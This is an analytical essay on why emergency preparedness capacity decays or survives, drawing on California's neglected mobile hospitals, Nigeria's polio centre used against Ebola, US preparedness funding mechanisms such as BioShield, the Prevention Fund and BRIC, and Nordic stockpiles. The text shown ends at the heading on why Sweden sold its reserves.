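In 2006 health officials feared that H5N1 avian influenza would begin to spread between people. The California Department of Finance (2006) argued that the state had to prepare even though nobody could say which strain would cause a pandemic. It added that other catastrophes were certain to happen and that the same equipment would be useful in them.

Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger asked for $400 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Flu Preparedness Would Make State a Leader* listed the main items, including $100 million for 7,183 ventilators, $50 million for 101 million respirator masks and $12 million for two mobile hospitals. California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal* noted that he proposed the money as one-time spending, although the equipment would need upkeep for as long as the state owned it.

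The state bought less than he had asked for. It acquired 50 million N95 respirators, 2,400 ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds, according to a newspaper investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020). But it bought three mobile hospitals instead of two. Each was a set of tents with 200 beds, operating rooms and equipment such as a digital X-ray machine.

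Published totals for the whole purchase range from $139.2 million, in a 2012 UCSF article, to more than $200 million, in Capital & Main's *Pandemic Nation*, probably because they include different items. ABC7 News reported both a total of $166.5 million and the cost of upkeep, so its figures are the most useful for comparing the purchase with the upkeep. The price of the hospitals comes from California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*, and subtracting it from ABC7's total gives the price of everything else.

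| Item | Purchase price | Yearly upkeep | Upkeep as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mobile hospitals | $18.3 million | $1.7 million | 9 per cent |
| Masks, ventilators and other supplies | $148.2 million | $4.1 million | 3 per cent |
| Everything | $166.5 million | $5.8 million | 3.5 per cent |

The hospitals were expensive to maintain because they contained machines and medicines, and because contractors had to be ready to set them up in less than three days. Eleven years of upkeep would cost the state as much as it had paid for the hospitals.

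### Why the upkeep was easy to cut

Jerry Brown became governor in January 2011 with a $26 billion deficit. His first budget cut funding for the upkeep of the mobile hospitals, which was about one fifteen-thousandth of that sum. *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011), from the California Governor's Budget, shows that the upkeep equalled 61 per cent of what the small agency that looked after the hospitals had received from the state's general fund for its own operations the year before. The budget kept the agency's $5.6 million in general-fund grants to local services, and the hospital cut eliminated no state jobs.

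Other cuts proposed that year would have hurt patients at once, whereas nobody would miss a mobile hospital until there was a disaster. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 3, 2011 Agendas* (2011) listed a proposal to limit adults on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for the poor, to ten doctor's visits a year, which would save $196.5 million. Capping the programme's spending on each patient's medical supplies would save $1.9 million, slightly more than the upkeep of the mobile hospitals.

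Assemblywoman Bonnie Lowenthal complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) that legislators of both parties had agreed to drop the hospitals' upkeep. She warned that neglected units would be almost useless in an emergency, because staff would first have to test and recalibrate the machines and replace old medicines. If she was right, the state was saving 9 per cent of the purchase price each year at the risk of losing the whole investment. Ignorance does not explain the cut, since Mark DeSaulnier, who chaired the Senate's budget subcommittee on health, told ABC7 News that the hospitals would save lives after a large earthquake, though he did not expect the legislature to pay for them.

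A rough calculation suggests that the upkeep was worth paying. If California needed the hospitals once in fifty years, it would spend about $86 million on upkeep for each use (50 × $1.727 million). At $9 million per life, close to the value US agencies used at the time, the hospitals would have to save about ten lives each time to justify the expense. That seems achievable with 600 beds after an earthquake that had destroyed ordinary hospitals. But spending on doctors' visits for the poor also saves lives, and does so every year.

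Fox and Hounds Daily's *Brown's Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later* excused the original cut but blamed Brown for not reversing it. This judgement is fair because the deficit closed within a few years and the risk of an earthquake or a pandemic did not fall.

A register of volunteer health workers was set to continue recruiting because the federal government paid for it. Some of the volunteers would have staffed the mobile hospitals, which California had decided not to maintain. The same 2011 budget included $231,000 of federal money for the register, and the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended approving this funding, noting that the register needed nothing from the general fund.

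### Where the equipment was in 2020

State officials tried to save the hospitals cheaply. Under one deal, the manufacturer waived its $1 million annual fee in return for permission to lease two of the three to other governments. Officials also considered cheaper warehouses, slower set-up and shipping the hospitals to Haiti. In March 2013 the agency's director, Howard Backer, told a Senate hearing that he had been "scraping together funds" for two years, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013). He had moved southern California's only unit north to save money and was using a federal grant to keep the equipment. *CA AB1827*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2015–16 session, sought $2 million to make at least one hospital ready within 72 hours. All three were then in storage near Sacramento, and nobody could have set them up in time for the first phase of a disaster.

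The state offered counties and hospitals the other supplies but no money to store them. The University of California, San Francisco, took some. By 2020, most of the equipment had gone to hospitals and health agencies. Some of the ventilators may therefore have been in use when Covid-19 arrived, but the state no longer had a large reserve to send wherever the need was greatest.

Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009) reported that, during that year's influenza pandemic, the state had sent 7.3 million of the masks to 27 counties by late November and had decided to distribute up to half the stock. About 21 million remained in 2020, all expired. Replacing them once at the price planned in 2006, about 50 cents each, would have cost about $10 million. Hospitals use such masks every day, so the state could also have supplied hospitals with its oldest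 masks and bought new ones to replace them, much as Finland rotates some of its emergency stocks.

The mobile hospitals were of some use during the pandemic despite years of neglect. The state split them up and lent the parts to ordinary hospitals. According to ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service on emergency preparedness, struggling hospitals received three to six tents each, which at times nearly doubled the space in their emergency departments. Lowenthal's warning was therefore too strong for the tents, which don't need recalibration.

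Better upkeep might not have made much more difference in this pandemic. California has about 73,000 acute-care hospital beds, and the three mobile hospitals would have added less than 1 per cent. Thompson reported for the Associated Press in *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals* that the state also spent nearly $200 million on temporary care sites, which helped little in its worst surge. Existing hospitals took more patients, although exhausted staff had to treat some in tents and cafeterias. The decision to stop the upkeep would have mattered much more if an earthquake had destroyed hospital buildings.

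The federal government had a similar problem with its ventilators. The New York Times (2020) found that 2,109 of the roughly 12,000 in the national stockpile were unavailable in the spring of 2020. The cause was a few months without maintenance. The maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer, and a dispute kept the new contractor from starting until late January.

California built another stockpile after Covid-19 and cut it during a later budget deficit, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*.

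### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

Emergency capacity can also fail when a government has kept paying for it. In 2012 the US health department signed contracts for three centres, in Maryland, North Carolina and Texas, that were to produce vaccine in an emergency. Emergent BioSolutions, which had long sold anthrax vaccine to the government, received an initial $163 million for its plant in Baltimore.

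In 2020 Emergent began making the main ingredients of Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccines there. By March 2021 it had contaminated up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis investigated with another committee and reported in May 2022 that poor quality had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. That August, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million.

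According to the subcommittee's notice of a hearing in 2021, the investigators had set out to examine failures to maintain the plant, train its staff and meet federal standards. These are the faults one would expect in a factory that rarely works at full scale. Good Morning America reported that Emergent's executives had privately raised urgent concerns about quality before production began. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) said that the government had hired the company despite its "history of serious deficiencies".

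Democrats wrote the congressional report, which criticised a Republican administration. It also accused Emergent of hiding problems from federal inspectors in February 2021. A company spokesman said Emergent had been "forthcoming", according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. Whether or not Emergent hid problems, the number of ruined doses shows that the plant was not ready.

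Lack of practice is only part of the explanation. Emergent made the last 135 million rejected doses between August 2021 and February 2022, when its staff had much more experience and the earlier failures were well known. The plant in North Carolina makes seasonal influenza vaccine every year, which gives its owner and regulators regular chances to find faults, though someone still has to correct them. But it did not have to produce Covid-19 vaccine on Emergent's scale, so the two plants are not a fair comparison of idle and warm capacity.

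### How Nigeria turned its polio centre to Ebola

In 2012 Nigeria was the only African country where polio had never stopped spreading, and it had 122 cases that year, up from 21 in 2010. A national body had coordinated the campaign for about ten years, but it worked mainly during vaccination drives. In October 2012 the government opened a permanent emergency operations centre in the capital, Abuja, followed by seven in northern states. Officials and foreign partners worked there under one incident manager, who could make decisions without waiting for senior approval. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* (Braka, Adamu and colleagues, 2023) describes staff who met twice a week in a "war room" and tracked vaccination teams every day.

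On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of about 21 million people. He collapsed at the airport and went to a private hospital, where doctors first treated him for malaria. When he did not improve, they isolated him and sent a blood sample to a laboratory in the city. By then he may have exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital.

The government opened an Ebola centre in Lagos on 23 July, the day of the diagnosis, and sent senior polio staff to start it, according to Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016) in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*. The polio centre's deputy incident manager took charge. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014) report in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* that the government chose him for his experience, rather than his rank, because he had run such a centre before. He brought office and technical staff with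 him.

They organised the work as they had organised the polio campaign. Six teams handled contact tracing, patient treatment, public information, laboratory tests, airports and ports, and overall coordination. Foreign agencies had to work through the centre instead of running their own operations. After each meeting, staff recorded every task with a deadline and the name of the person responsible, and checked progress the next day.

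Contact tracing relied most on the polio staff. Ebola symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, so tracers had to find everyone who had been near a patient and visit them daily for three weeks to take their temperature. Lagos needed more than 150 tracers, and many of the skills they used came directly from polio work.

| Polio work | Ebola work |
|---|---|
| Searching communities for children with sudden limp paralysis, a sign of polio | Finding and listing everyone who had met a patient |
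| Tracking vaccination teams with Android phones | Reporting each contact's daily check by phone |
| Persuading families to accept vaccination or give samples | Persuading reluctant contacts to cooperate |
| Managing vehicles and supplies for campaigns | Managing vehicles and supplies for the response |

Shuaib and colleagues counted 19 confirmed cases, one probable case, eight deaths and 894 contacts by 24 September. Tracers had made about 18,500 visits, or nearly 21 per contact, so they came close to completing the full three weeks of follow-up for everyone. Vaz and colleagues give a final count of 892 contacts and report that tracers lost track of only one. WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October.

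One contact who escaped the system greatly added to the work. He fell ill, secretly flew from Lagos to Port Harcourt for treatment and infected others there. *Epidemiological profile of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria, July-September 2014* reports only four cases in Port Harcourt, but 530 of the 892 contacts lived in the surrounding state.

### How much the polio centre explains

Nigeria had other advantages. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* stresses early detection, the leadership of the Lagos State government and support from companies and foreign agencies. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the virus had spread for weeks before anyone identified it. Nigeria's outbreak began with one man in a hospital whose doctors suspected Ebola, and a laboratory in the same city could confirm it. Most of the researchers who credited the polio centre also worked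 for the organisations that ran the response.

Even so, a new team without experienced staff probably could not have traced nearly 900 people so thoroughly. A country without the polio centre might still have stopped the outbreak, but probably more slowly, and each extra patient would have meant dozens more contacts to trace.

The response was weakest in tasks that polio work had not involved, such as running isolation wards. The first ward opened late because few Nigerian health workers would care for Ebola patients. They had not been trained to do so safely, and had seen many colleagues in other countries die. Eleven of Nigeria's 19 confirmed patients were health workers. The polio programme had given Nigeria skilled people but no emergency fund, and money from the national government came slowly, so Lagos State and outside donors paid for the early work.

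The eight polio centres cost about $5.6 million a year to rent and run, according to Braka and colleagues, almost the same as the upkeep of California's whole stock. The $5.6 million excludes most staff wages, and costs are much lower in Nigeria. More importantly, the polio campaign would have needed the centres anyway, so Nigeria paid almost nothing extra for the part of its capacity that it used against Ebola.

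### An influenza network in use since 1952

The polio centre was less than two years old when Ebola arrived, so it can't show whether warm capacity lasts. WHO's global influenza network is better evidence. It began in 1952 and now includes about 150 national laboratories in more than 120 countries. The laboratories test patient samples throughout the year and send some of the viruses to seven larger centres, which study how the viruses are changing. Twice a year, WHO uses the results to recommend which strains manufacturers should put in the next seasonal vaccine.

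Influenza viruses change so quickly that vaccine manufacturers need new advice every season. The laboratories therefore get constant practice at recognising unusual viruses, which they also have to do at the start of a pandemic. In 2009 scientists in the network identified the new H1N1 strain in April and had viruses ready for vaccine development by late May. Many of the national laboratories later used their staff and machines to test for Covid-19.

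The network also has users who would suffer if it closed. Under a 2011 agreement, companies that use it contribute $28 million a year to pandemic preparedness, half the network's estimated running cost. But regular use of the laboratories did not speed up the factories, whose vaccine came too late in 2009.

### Why regular use helps, and when it does not

People who do a job every week stay good at it and train their successors. They also notice faults while they are still easy to fix. A broken phone system in the polio campaign would have delayed a vaccination drive, but the weaknesses of Emergent's plant led to the loss of hundreds of millions of doses during a pandemic.

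Regular use also creates people who will defend the budget. Braka and colleagues questioned 18 people about the future of the Nigerian centres, and 15 expected closure to harm the coordination of other health programmes. Most worked in or near the polio programme, so they were not impartial judges of its value. But California's mobile hospitals lacked people with a similar interest in keeping them, such as surgeons who used them every month and would have objected in 2011.

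One drawback of keeping capacity in use is that routine work can leave staff no time for an emergency. Nigerian polio staff also helped with outbreaks of measles, yellow fever and meningitis, but Braka and colleagues found that their main duties sometimes left them too stretched to give much direct support. During the Ebola outbreak, WHO moved 25 polio workers from unaffected states, who had to leave their usual work. This was reasonable for three months, but an absence of three years would have harmed the polio programme. A government therefore still has to pay for some spare capacity or decide beforehand which routine work can stop.

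Capacity in daily use also helps only when the emergency requires similar work. Responding to either polio or Ebola requires people to search for cases and win families' trust. No ordinary service needs 600 spare beds in tents or a reserve of antivirals for a pandemic, and leasing the mobile hospitals to other governments could have left them abroad when an earthquake struck. For such resources, a government may have to pay for idle capacity and test it regularly.

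The capacity also depends on the programme that uses it. Africa was certified free of wild polio in August 2020, which removed the main reason for Nigeria's centres. They have stayed in use since then because of outbreaks of a strain descended from the live vaccine. Ten of the 18 people Braka and colleagues questioned thought Nigerian governments could not afford the extra resources the centres would need to serve other programmes.

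### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the international partnership behind the campaign, announced that its 2026 budget would be 40 per cent smaller because of foreign aid cuts. It planned to concentrate on vaccination and surveillance where the risk of polio was highest. Nigeria still has polio outbreaks, so it may keep more of its capacity than most countries. Countries that have eliminated polio stand to lose more, though they could still need that capacity to respond to Ebola or yellow fever.

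The influenza network lost the support of WHO's largest government donor, the United States, which announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO and did so a year later. Two of the network's seven larger centres are American, including one at the CDC. American scientists still took part in the February 2025 meeting that chose vaccine strains, and WHO issued its recommendation on time. The United States and other countries have a reason to keep sharing viruses for the seasonal vaccine, since American manufacturers need data from abroad and other countries benefit from American laboratories.

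## US attempts to protect preparedness money from yearly budget decisions

Most American preparedness programmes depend on annual appropriations, money that Congress must approve each year. The president sends Congress a budget request, and committees in both chambers write twelve spending bills for the fiscal year. The fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Each bill has a spending limit. Public health preparedness is mostly funded in the same bill as medical research, schools and job training, so more money for it usually leaves less for the others. If Congress misses the deadline, it either temporarily extends the old budget or lets part of the government shut down.

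A preparedness programme does badly in yearly budget decisions when its last crisis was years ago, because its managers can't point to recent victims or show what last year's money prevented. Federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275.5 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*. By 2017, emergency preparedness grants for state and local health departments were 40 per cent below their 2006 peak, according to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*.

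Congress has several times funded preparedness in ways that don't require a new vote each year. It set aside ten years of funding for drugs against bioterrorism, created a permanent appropriation for public health, and tied grants for disaster protection to the cost of disaster relief.

### Project BioShield's ten-year reserve

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government wanted vaccines and treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches, but drug companies had little reason to make them. Developing a drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the only large customer for one against anthrax or smallpox was the Strategic National Stockpile. A company would have to spend the money first and hope the government still wanted the drug years later. Even then, the government could bargain down the price because the company had almost no other buyers.

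Congress responded with Project BioShield, appropriating $5.593 billion in 2003 for purchases over ten years. A 2004 law let the health department commit to buying a product up to eight years before delivery. Each contract fixed a quantity and a price, according to *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), a report by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service. Companies could receive part of the price for reaching milestones, but they had to deliver the product to receive the rest. These terms protected taxpayers when the first contract failed. VaxGen had agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $879 million, but it missed a milestone, and the department ended the contract in 2006 at a cost of about $2 million.

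The promise to buy was only as good as the reserve behind it, and Congress took money out in seven of the ten years.

| Use of the BioShield reserve, fiscal years 2004–2013 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts for drugs and vaccines | $3,309 million |
| Moved to earlier-stage development of similar products | $1,825 million |
| Moved to basic research on biodefence and new infections | $304 million |
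| Moved to pandemic influenza | $137 million |
| Cancelled | $25 million |

Congress diverted about 41 per cent of the reserve, but nearly all of that money stayed in biodefence or pandemic work. Most went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a part of the health department that supports products not yet ready for a BioShield contract. Without this support, fewer products would have reached the stockpile. But the transfers spared Congress from finding new money. Congress first funded this part of BARDA's work directly in fiscal year 2014, after the reserve had expired. It provided $415 million, the same amount it had taken from the reserve in each of the three previous years.

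The reserve was an easy target because the department spent it slowly, at an average of $330 million a year instead of the $560 million that Congress had planned. By July 2010 the department had spent about $2 billion, and some in Congress wanted to cut what remained. Robert Kadlec, the former Bush adviser, called the idea "incomprehensible" while the country was fighting terrorists abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bioterrorism experts condemn a move to cut reserve money* (2010). But nine years had passed since the anthrax letters killed five people. Like California's mobile hospitals, money that the department had not yet promised to any company had few defenders.

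It is harder to tell how much the diversions weakened the guarantee, because a list of the drugs the government bought doesn't show which projects companies never started. The Daily Signal reported that the government's biodefence science board warned against moving the money, even to worthy projects, because repeated diversions cast doubt on the government's commitment. This is plausible, since a company considering an eight-year project in 2011 could see the balance falling.

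When Congress resumed yearly votes on the money in fiscal year 2014, it gave BioShield $255 million, less than half the yearly amount it had authorised. With BARDA's $415 million, however, the total for that first year was $670 million, more than the $513 million a year that the reserve had provided on average for the same two purposes.

The companies complained that they could no longer know in advance how much money would be available, which made it harder to attract investors. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that NASA and the Defense Department buy complex equipment over many years with annual appropriations. But BioShield's purchases are more uneven, because several products may be ready in one year and none in the next. Congress eased this problem by letting the 2014 money remain available until it was spent.

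Even when drugs were paid for in advance, it remained unsettled who would replace them when they expired. The department used the reserve for some replacements, but the science board expected the cost to increasingly strain the stockpile's own budget, which Congress voted on each year. The department found a cheaper method for two radiation drugs, whose manufacturers store the government's supply and keep it fresh by rotating their commercial stock through it.

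### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, created the Prevention and Public Health Fund and gave it money every year with no end date. The amount was to rise from $500 million in fiscal year 2010 to $2 billion a year starting in 2015. This mandatory spending continues unless Congress passes a law to stop it, so it doesn't need the yearly renewal that an annual appropriation does.

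Congress soon passed such laws. Legislators who want to spend more on one thing often have to find savings elsewhere, and money promised for future years is convenient to cut because nobody has received it yet. In February 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion from the fund over nine years to prevent a cut in Medicare's payments to doctors, according to the American Public Health Association (2020). In December 2016 it took another $3.5 billion to help pay for the 21st Century Cures Act. In *Deeply Disappointed Congress Utilized the Prevention Fund* (2016), Trust for America's Health objected to the second cut, although it supported parts of the act, including money to tackle opioid addiction. Two more laws over the next fifteen months took a further $2.1 billion.

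Under the original law, the fund would have provided $23.0 billion from 2010 to 2023. Agencies received $12.3 billion, or 53 per cent, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). As the law stood in January 2024, the fund was not due to receive the full $2 billion a year until after 2029.

The fund still did better than many programmes that relied on yearly votes. Despite several proposals to repeal it, it provided at least $841 million every year from 2013 to 2023. The hospital grants, by comparison, lost almost half their value between 2003 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service's overview of CDC funding (2026) still covered the fund's allocations.

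The executive also used the money for other purposes. Until 2013 the health secretary could decide how to divide it, and that year the department spent $454 million, almost half of what was available, on enrolling people in health insurance. It argued that insured people get more preventive care. Supporters and opponents of the fund both objected, and CDC's share fell from $809 million to $463 million. Since fiscal year 2014 Congress has used its yearly spending laws to name the programmes that receive the money and to ban other transfers. Permanent law still sets the amount, but what to spend it on is again decided each year.

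The fund probably added little to public health spending. The Congressional Research Service found that CDC's core funding, adjusted for inflation, did not exceed its 2010 level in any year up to 2023, although the fund supplied 7 to 13 per cent of it from 2011 onwards. Public health groups concluded that Congress was using the fund to replace ordinary appropriations. Congress probably did this to some extent, but CDC might have lost even more money without the fund.

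Only part of the money went to preparedness. In 2023 the largest items were vaccination ($419 million), general grants to states ($160 million) and work against smoking ($126 million). Epidemiology and laboratory capacity, which matters more directly in an outbreak, received $40 million.

### The BRIC mitigation grants

The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC), which Congress created in 2018, pays for projects such as flood walls, pumping stations and tornado shelters. To fund it, FEMA can set aside up to 6 per cent of the estimated cost of certain grants after major disasters. If those grants were estimated at $10 billion after a hurricane, FEMA could set aside up to $600 million for protection against later disasters. Congress rarely refuses to pay for relief, so preparedness money grows with relief spending instead of competing with it. The set-aside would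 shrink in a long quiet period, but the United States has costly disasters almost every year. Congress also funded BRIC directly in the 2021 infrastructure law.

On 2 April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, cancelled the next round of grants and refused to fund projects the agency had selected but not yet awarded. FEMA called the programme "wasteful and ineffective". The decision halted about $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). The states that later sued counted everything FEMA had selected over four years, which came to nearly 2,000 projects and $4.5 billion, according to Cal OES's *BRIC Amended Complaint*.

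Republicans and Democrats in Congress objected. CBS News found that two thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for Trump in 2024, so the administration was willing to cancel protection in many places that had supported it. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that presidents did not direct preparedness spending towards their own voters. CBS described the effect on Trump-voting counties as disproportionate, but the figure does not support this, because Trump won well over two thirds of all counties.

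FEMA's claim that BRIC was wasteful was a weak reason to end the whole programme. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reported that the states cited a National Institute of Building Sciences study, which found that each dollar spent on disaster mitigation saved about $6. The savings the states claimed covered two decades, so most of the evidence must come from programmes older than BRIC. FEMA also complained that the Biden administration had made BRIC too bureaucratic and too focused on climate change. Even if that was true, FEMA could have changed the rules without abandoning projects already under way.

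More than 20 states sued in July 2025. On 5 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) temporarily barred FEMA from spending BRIC money for other purposes, and on 11 December Judge Richard Stearns ruled that ending the programme was unlawful. According to Bloomberg Government, FEMA had broken the law by moving money to relief and by refusing to provide a minimum amount for prevention each year. FEMA did not release the money, so the states returned to court, and on 6 March 2026 Stearns ordered it to take the steps needed to restore the programme.

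On 25 March FEMA invited applications for up to $1 billion in new grants, covering fiscal years 2024 and 2025. FEMA would no longer pay for local governments to plan their protection. Communities with older awards were still waiting for their money. WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate* (2026) reported that North Carolina's justice department had seen no money and that the town of Hickory could not start protecting its wastewater plant from floods.

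Yearly budget decisions were part of the reason for the delay, because the staff who had to approve BRIC grants depended on yearly appropriations even though the programme's set-aside did not. Stearns accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze had slowed FEMA's response to his ruling, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The homeland security department, which includes FEMA, had been without new appropriations since 14 February. The Oregon Department of Emergency Management explained in *Following Pushback from Oregon Officials, Federal BRIC Mitigation Funding Resuming* (2026) that federal staff could work on only three grant programmes during the lapse, one of them for the football World Cup.

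In late 2026, the Oregon Department of Justice's timeline of the case, *FEMA Disaster Mitigation Grants*, recorded no appeal, and its latest entry was still the order of 6 March. The 120-day period for new applications should have ended in July, but FEMA had apparently not announced any awards from that round. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in late October FEMA offered $400 million to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants. It is unclear whether any of this money came from BRIC.

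### A proposal to exempt health defence from spending caps

A 2011 law capped the total that Congress could vote each year for ordinary programmes. In May 2020 Tom Frieden, who had led CDC from 2009 to 2017, proposed to a House subcommittee that Congress designate certain health programmes as "Health Defense Operations" and exempt them from the caps. Congress would still decide each year how much to give them, but money for disease surveillance would no longer have to come at the expense of schools or medical research.

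Frieden's model was the Overseas Contingency Operations account, which Congress used to pay for wars outside the budget caps. Prevent Epidemics, the website of the campaign for the designation, noted that even mandatory money is often "siphoned off during calm periods". Frieden's organisation, Resolve to Save Lives, also wanted the programmes to tell Congress each year how much money they needed (*Health Defense Operations Letter to Congress*, 2020). The National Institutes of Health already sends such estimates for cancer, HIV/AIDS and Alzheimer's research. These estimates make it harder for a president to hide a shortfall by requesting too little.

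Tom Cole, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, called the exemption "a very good idea", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers weigh creating health fund exempt from budget caps* (2020). Boccia, Bogie and colleagues (2020) opposed it in *A Proposed "Health Defense Operations" Slush Fund Won't Protect U.S*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation. They pointed out that the war account had received $79.5 billion in fiscal year 2020, when the military was not engaged in new operations abroad. Government auditors had estimated in 2017 that nearly $50 billion a year from the account paid for activities that would continue even without a war. Boccia and colleagues expected health agencies to use an exemption in the same way, and criticised the CDC for working on problems such as obesity and smoking instead of outbreaks.

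Critics of the proposed exemption also argued that Congress can already vote emergency money outside the caps. But Congress usually does so once a crisis has begun, when it is too late to train staff or build laboratories. A better objection is that agencies would gradually use the exempt money for ordinary expenses. The history of the war account suggests this, though it also suggests that an exemption would keep money coming. The Alliance for Stronger FDA's *Understanding Tom Frieden's Proposed HDO* (2020) explained that some supporters saw the proposal partly as a way around a dispute over the 2021 cap.

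Congress does not appear to have adopted the designation. The caps expired after fiscal year 2021, which removed the immediate reason for an exemption. Congress capped spending again for 2024 and 2025, however.

### The democratic objection

Yearly votes serve a democratic purpose because elected representatives compare each programme with the alternatives and answer to voters for the result. Managers with protected funding don't have to show each year that their programme does more good than a clinic or a school would. In a deficit, protecting one programme means deeper cuts to the rest, as it would have in California in 2011. Supporters of almost any programme can argue that theirs deserves the same protection, and if a legislature agreed with all of them, it would have little of the budget left to decide each year.

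Protecting money also makes it harder to move when threats change. The health department spent about 90 per cent of BioShield's purchasing money on anthrax, smallpox and botulism, and bought nothing against eight other threats on its official list. George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, thought the country needed antibiotics for ordinary infections far more. Some diversions were sensible for this reason. In March 2009, a month before laboratories identified the new H1N1 strain, Congress moved $137 million from the reserve to pandemic influenza, which it could not have done if the reserve had been fully protected.

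Protected funding also lets one majority make spending choices for later ones. In 2003 Congress committed money for a period that included three presidential elections, and the Prevention Fund has no end date. People who voted for different priorities in those elections could reasonably object to paying for a decision they had no part in. This objection has limited force in the US cases because a later Congress can change the arrangements with an ordinary law. It is more serious for arrangements that are harder to undo, and it also applies to the Finnish stockpile levy and the Dutch Delta Fund for flood defence.

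Legislators can scrutinise a programme without voting on its money every year. They can fund it for a fixed term, which makes them reconsider it on a known date. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a term of more than one year but less than four might suit BioShield, because a longer term gives later Congresses more chances to move the money. The government can also publish reviews of whether a threat is still serious. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required it to reassess each threat on BioShield's list and barred it from using the fund against any that no longer qualified. Auditors can check whether the money was spent as intended.

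These safeguards can lapse too. The health department had to publish how it used the Prevention Fund, but as of January 2024 the latest table it had published was for fiscal year 2016. Congress was still putting money into the war account three years after auditors reported on it in 2017. A review is more likely to have an effect if legislators must vote on its findings. Funding could continue until they voted, so that a programme would not end just because Congress was busy.

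Yearly decisions also do not guarantee careful scrutiny. In *The spurious rationale for killing the public health fund*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities rejected the claim that the Prevention Fund escaped oversight, noting that Congress had controlled its use in detail since 2014. But the amount for each programme then changed little from year to year, which suggests that Congress mostly repeated its earlier choices.

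### Who can break each arrangement

Congress and the executive can both weaken each of these arrangements, but by different means.

| Arrangement | Congress | The executive |
|---|---|---|
| BioShield reserve | Cancel or move money not yet committed to a contract | Sign few contracts, leaving a balance for Congress to take |
| BioShield's yearly money since 2014 | Vote less | Move up to $1.4 billion of the 2014–2018 money to earlier-stage development |
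| Prevention Fund | Reduce it by law, or cut other health spending to match | Choose other uses, until Congress took over the choice in 2014 |
| BRIC set-aside | Repeal it, or leave FEMA without money for staff | Cancel or delay grants until a court intervenes |
| Proposed health defence designation | Vote less, or end the exemption | Request too little, or delay spending |

Courts can help only against the executive, and only if someone is in a position to sue. Stearns could order FEMA to obey a law Congress had passed, but no judge could have made Congress return what it took from BioShield or the Prevention Fund, because Congress had changed the law. The states could sue because FEMA had withheld grants from them, and a drug company with a signed contract could also sue. Few people would have a comparable claim if a president left the White House pandemic office empty or let a stockpile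 expire.

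## Finland and Sweden after the Cold War: stockpiles kept and stockpiles sold

In 1990 Finland and Sweden both held large reserves of food, fuel and other goods in case a war cut off their trade. Within about twelve years Sweden had sold nearly all of its reserves, and since 2015 it has been trying to rebuild them. Finland kept its stockpiles and pays for them largely through an energy levy that doesn't need a yearly vote.

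### What Sweden had stored

Sweden stayed out of both world wars, but the fighting disrupted its trade, and during the first war some food queues turned into riots. After 1945 its governments planned for a total blockade of up to three years, during which the country would gradually become self-sufficient. SOU's *Livsmedelsberedskap för en ny tid* (2024), a government inquiry into food preparedness, describes stocks of bread grain, yellow peas, coffee, sugar and raw materials for margarine that equalled about two months' consumption in calories. The state also stored animal feed, fertiliser, fuel, hospital beds, medicines and scalpels, according to The Local's *Swedish inquiry recommends storing food to strengthen resilience for war* (2024).

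Each year the managers of Sweden's stocks sold and replaced some 50,000 tonnes of food and 80,000 tonnes of farm supplies, so the food did not spoil in storage. Private and cooperative grain merchants held about three quarters of the bread grain and oilseed feed. In the early 1990s the state spent about SEK 175 million a year from its budget running the food stocks, or roughly SEK 315 million in 2023 prices.

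Sweden was still expanding these stocks shortly before it sold them. According to Ingemarsdotter and Eriksson's history of Swedish supply planning, *Vi får klara oss själva*, the country increased the number of food stores in the north from 40 to just over 70 between 1991 and 1994, because an enemy could have cut the region's long supply lines.

### Why Sweden sold

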